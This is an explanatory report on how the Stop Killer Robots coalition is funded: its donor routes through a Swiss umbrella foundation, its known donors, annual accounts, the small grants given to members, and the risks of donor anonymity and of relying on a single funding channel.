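Since about the end of 2018, most of the coalition's money has come through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva, an umbrella foundation that takes gifts from many donors and passes them on to chosen projects. The people who gave the coalition's money are anonymous, so outsiders can trace it only from the foundation onwards.

### The route of a donation

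Until August 2025, donors of large gifts paid the foundation in Switzerland, which passed the money to Mines Action Canada, the coalition's legal host, before the coalition could spend it. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots terms of reference from 2018, the agreement between the foundation and the host made the donations tax-exempt.

The coordinator drafted the budget, and Mines Action Canada recorded the money under headings based on it. Both had to sign each payment. Mines Action Canada sent a financial report to the coordinator every month and to the steering committee every quarter. Both signatories came from organisations with seats on that committee, so the main independent check was the annual audit by the chartered accountants Parker Prins Lebano.

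Human Rights Watch acted as fiscal sponsor for the coalition's charitable giving programme in the United States, which means that it accepted small donations from the public on the coalition's behalf. Online donations came to just under $1,000 in the year to March 2019, and to $670 two years later, including gifts that employees made from their salaries. Human Rights Watch still had this role in early 2025, but the report for that year does not mention it.

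The Swiss association has received funds in its own name since August 2025. RSM, an accounting and advisory firm with offices in Switzerland, manages the association's finances and keeps its accounts, according to the Stop Killer Robots report for 2025. The report does not specify who must now authorise a payment.

### The known donors

The coalition started with very little money of its own. Its activity report for 2018 lists two early funders, the Network for Social Change and the Oak Foundation, which gave $25,000 each in the financial years 2015 and 2017. The coalition could manage on so little because Human Rights Watch employed its coordinator and it had no other dedicated staff.

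This changed when several anonymous individuals began to give through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation. With their help, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots raised its whole budget for 2019, about 1.2 million US dollars or Swiss francs, which were then worth nearly the same.

| Donor | When it gave | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| Network for Social Change | Financial year 2015 | $25,000 |
| Oak Foundation | Financial year 2017 | $25,000 |
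| Austrian foreign ministry | September 2018 | €6,500 |
| Anonymous donors, through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation | Since 2018–19 | No separate figure |
| United Peace International | 2023–24 and 2024–25 | None |
| Canton of Geneva | Listed in October 2026 | None |
| City of Geneva | Listed in October 2026 | None |

Austria was the first government to fund the coalition. The accounts for the year to March 2020 include 7,100 from governments. This is roughly the dollar value of the Austrian gift, so it may be the same contribution recorded late.

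United Peace International, a private Japanese donor, paid for outreach and advocacy in the two years to March 2025. It is not on the current donor list on the Stop Killer Robots website, which includes only the foundation, the canton and the city. It may have stopped giving, or the list may be incomplete.

The coalition has a few other sources of income. In 2020 it won the Ypres Peace Prize, which the Belgian city awards after a vote mostly by schoolchildren. It used part of the prize money to pay for ten young campaigners to attend its meeting in Costa Rica in early 2023. It opened an online shop in December 2022, but the 2025 accounts show only CHF 475 in sales, under a services heading that may not cover the shop. In late 2025 it also began asking for donations through a Substack newsletter.

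### Donor anonymity

The coalition used to disclose slightly more about its main donors. In its report for the year to March 2021, it attributed most of its funding to an "anonymous, Geneva-based group of private donors" who gave through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation. Later reports name only the foundation, though it may just be passing on other people's money. It is unclear whether the same group still gives.

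Private donors can have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as avoiding many other requests for money. An umbrella foundation also offers some safeguards. The Swiss Philanthropy Foundation says it checks the organisations it supports and monitors how they use the funds, and it presumably knows who its donors are.

Member organisations and diplomats cannot tell from the public documents whether a donor has an interest in the outcome of the treaty talks. A large donor might own shares in an arms or AI company, or might favour a particular kind of treaty. There is no evidence of either, but the documents would not reveal it. They also do not show whether the money comes mostly from one person or is spread across several. The coalition could address much of this without naming anyone, for example by publishing the number of donors, the largest donor's share and any conditions attached to the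 gifts.

### The accounts up to March 2025

The most detailed accounts cover the two years to March 2021. Foundations supplied 99% of income in the first year and 97% in the second. The currency is almost certainly the US dollar, because the grant and online donation amounts nearly match the dollar figures elsewhere in the same report.

| Item | Year to March 2020 | Year to March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
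| Total income | 1,382,708 | 1,164,929 |
| Income from foundations | 1,375,608 | 1,133,336 |
| Grants and other support for campaigning by members | 422,782 | 428,660 |
| Campaign outreach team | 325,507 | 380,578 |
| International and regional meetings | 314,485 | 21,680 |
| Media and communications | 111,517 | 166,254 |
| Indirect costs | 145,899 | 120,697 |
| Total spending | 1,320,190 | 1,117,869 |
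| Surplus | 62,518 | 47,060 |

The largest change was in spending on meetings, which fell by 93% when the pandemic stopped diplomats and campaigners from travelling. Spending on media work rose by half. Both surpluses, which totalled $109,578, went into a reserve fund. That was enough for about five weeks of spending at the 2020–21 rate.

Indirect costs, which the accounts do not explain, were about 11% of spending each year. They probably covered administration by the host. The accounts also leave out the time that member organisations' staff gave to the campaign, so they understate what it cost to run.

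Public figures for the other years are incomplete. The activity report for 2018–19 has no accounts and refers readers to the audited statement for the following year. The annual reports for 2021–22 and 2022–23 include statements of operations as images, without the figures in the text, and the table leaves those years out.

In the next two reports, Stop Killer Robots' *2023 Annual Report* and *2024 Annual Report*, and on their web pages, the coalition promised to publish audited accounts later. The report for 2024–25 contains a provisional statement in US dollars. It is unclear whether the audited accounts have since appeared.

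The *Biennial Report April 2023* of Mines Action Canada, the coalition's host, shows spending on Stop Killer Robots of 1,961,894 in the year to March 2024 and 1,834,096 in the year to March 2025. These are presumably Canadian dollars, which would make the sums worth roughly US$1.45 million and US$1.3 million at the time. The coalition was therefore spending more than in 2020–21, but the accounts give the spending as a single line, without a breakdown.

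The same accounts show that the host, Mines Action Canada, depended heavily on the coalition, which accounted for about three-quarters of its spending in those two years. If the host kept the indirect costs as payment for its work, it had a financial interest in the arrangement while sitting on the committee that could end it. Any such interest evidently did not prevent the committee from ending the arrangement and moving to Geneva.

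### The first accounts of the Swiss association

RSM prepared the association's first financial statement, which runs to 31 December 2025. It describes only about five months of work, from August.

| Item | CHF | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | 720,939 | – |
| Grants received | 477,813 | – |
| Sales | 475 | – |
| **Total income** | **1,199,228** | – |
| Media and communications | 110,662 | 23% |
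| Staff | 105,738 | 22% |
| National programme support | 68,351 | 14% |
| International action and meetings | 62,523 | 13% |
| Research and monitoring | 52,877 | 11% |
| Other operating expenses | 41,912 | 9% |
| Financial costs | 39,360 | 8% |
| **Total spending** | **481,424** | 100% |
| Net financial income | 16,958 | – |
| **Surplus** | **734,763** | – |

The association spent CHF 481,424 in five months, a rate of about CHF 1.16 million a year, which is close to the income it had already received. It seems to have taken in roughly a year's money and had time to spend less than half of it. That would explain why the surplus equals 61% of income, a share that would be extraordinary for a campaign in a normal year. At the same rate of spending, the surplus would last between seven and eight months.

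Some of the income may be money that Mines Action Canada, the host, had been holding for the coalition. At the end of March 2025 the host had 825,221 in deferred contributions, which is money donors had given for future work. That would be roughly CHF 500,000, but it covered all the host's projects, and the coalition had four more months of bills to pay before the association took over. A transfer of this money could explain part of the surplus, but probably not all of it.

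The host's accounts contain another possible trace of a transfer. Mines Action Canada made a surplus of 261,823 in the year to March 2025, yet its net assets fell by 201,919. About 464,000 must have left its net assets in some other way, which its summary does not explain. The coalition's reserves may have been part of this sum, although the host's financial year ended four months before the association began operating.

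The association's statement has no line for transferred balances. The annual report does not mention an audit or include a balance sheet, which would show what the association owned and owed. RSM, which also audits companies, kept the association's books and prepared the statement, so it could not have independently checked them.

The staff figure is surprisingly low. Even if the team had only five people, the number listed on the website in October 2026, CHF 105,738 over five months would average about CHF 4,200 a month each. Some salaries or consultants' fees are probably counted under research or media, and another organisation may have kept paying some of the team for part of the period. The 22% is therefore a poor guide to how much the coalition spends on people.

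### The Small Grants Programme

The coalition has shared part of its income with its member organisations since April 2018. They apply for grants in rounds, usually two a year, and use the money to campaign in their own country or region or on a particular theme.

The grants pay for work such as briefings for parliamentarians, translations, research papers, workshops and street actions. In 2024–25 organisers from World BEYOND War, an anti-war network, used one to seek signatures for the parliamentary pledge in Senegal, the Gambia, Togo and Nigeria. The Committee of 100, a Finnish peace organisation, published a paper on the effects of an arms race in autonomous weapons. In Pakistan, the Sustainable Peace and Development Organization made videos in which young people explained why they supported the campaign.

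| Year to March | Total grants (US$) | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 372,796 | 34 |
| 2020 | 420,084 | – |
| 2021 | 425,100 | 62 |
| 2022 | 417,000 | 28 |
| 2023 | 309,200 | 30 |
| 2024 | 224,900 | 28 |
| 2025 | 232,280 | 26 |

The first two totals are the sums of the individual rounds. The coalition gave its members about $2.4 million over seven years, if all the reports use US dollars.

The country figures are less reliable. According to the Stop Killer Robots report for 2024–25, the programme had reached 59 countries since 2018, but the figure for the year to March 2021 alone was 62. The higher number probably includes every country covered by a regional project, while the later reports count only national projects.

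Grants fell by 46% between 2021–22 and 2023–24 and have barely recovered. The coalition's total spending did not fall in the same way. Support for members' campaigning accounted for 38% of spending in 2020–21, but small grants made up less than a fifth in 2024–25, based on an approximate conversion of the host's figures to dollars. By then, a larger share of spending went to central work, including a larger staff than in 2021.

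Grants averaged about $8,900 per country in 2024–25, down from $14,900 three years earlier. Both figures overstate the funding for national projects because the totals include regional and thematic work. A grant of this size can pay for an event or a short report but would rarely cover a full-time campaigner for a year.

The grants also go to richer countries. In 2020–21 Africa and Europe each had a quarter of the supported programmes, but European projects received $126,161 and African projects $81,000. Higher prices in Europe may explain much of the difference. Even so, the grants did little that year to offset the advantages of organisations in rich countries.

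Organisations linked to the steering committee, which oversees the programme, can also receive grants. WILPF Sweden used its first grant, in 2020–21, to produce a 30-page policy paper, and it won the support of two Swedish parties. WILPF had a seat on the committee at the time. This was not improper if its representatives stayed out of the decision, but the annual reports do not describe a rule on such conflicts. They also do not show how much each recipient received, so members cannot compare their grants with those of others.

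### Dependence on one channel

Relying on the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation has allowed the coalition to grow quickly with very little fundraising, but it also means that a decision by a few unknown people could force it to cut staff and grants within months. The risk is much lower with ten donors who decide separately than with one, even if all ten use the same foundation. A long campaign needs steady income, and the CCW talks may now continue until 2028.

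The coalition acknowledged the problem in its 2024–25 report and made it a priority for 2025 to find more donors and secure multi-year funding. It has since listed the canton and the city of Geneva as donors. But the foundation still provided most of the money in 2025, and the coalition has not published a target for reducing the foundation's share. In 2026 it advertised two senior posts that included fundraising, one of which involved seeking money from governments, among other donors.

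Government money would create difficulties because the coalition lobbies the states it might ask for funds, and opponents of a treaty could portray it as a mouthpiece for Austria or another supportive government. Still, governments that led the way to the landmine and cluster munition treaties also funded civil society work on them. Governments normally disclose their grants, which would make the coalition's finances easier to examine, even if it had to defend its independence more often.
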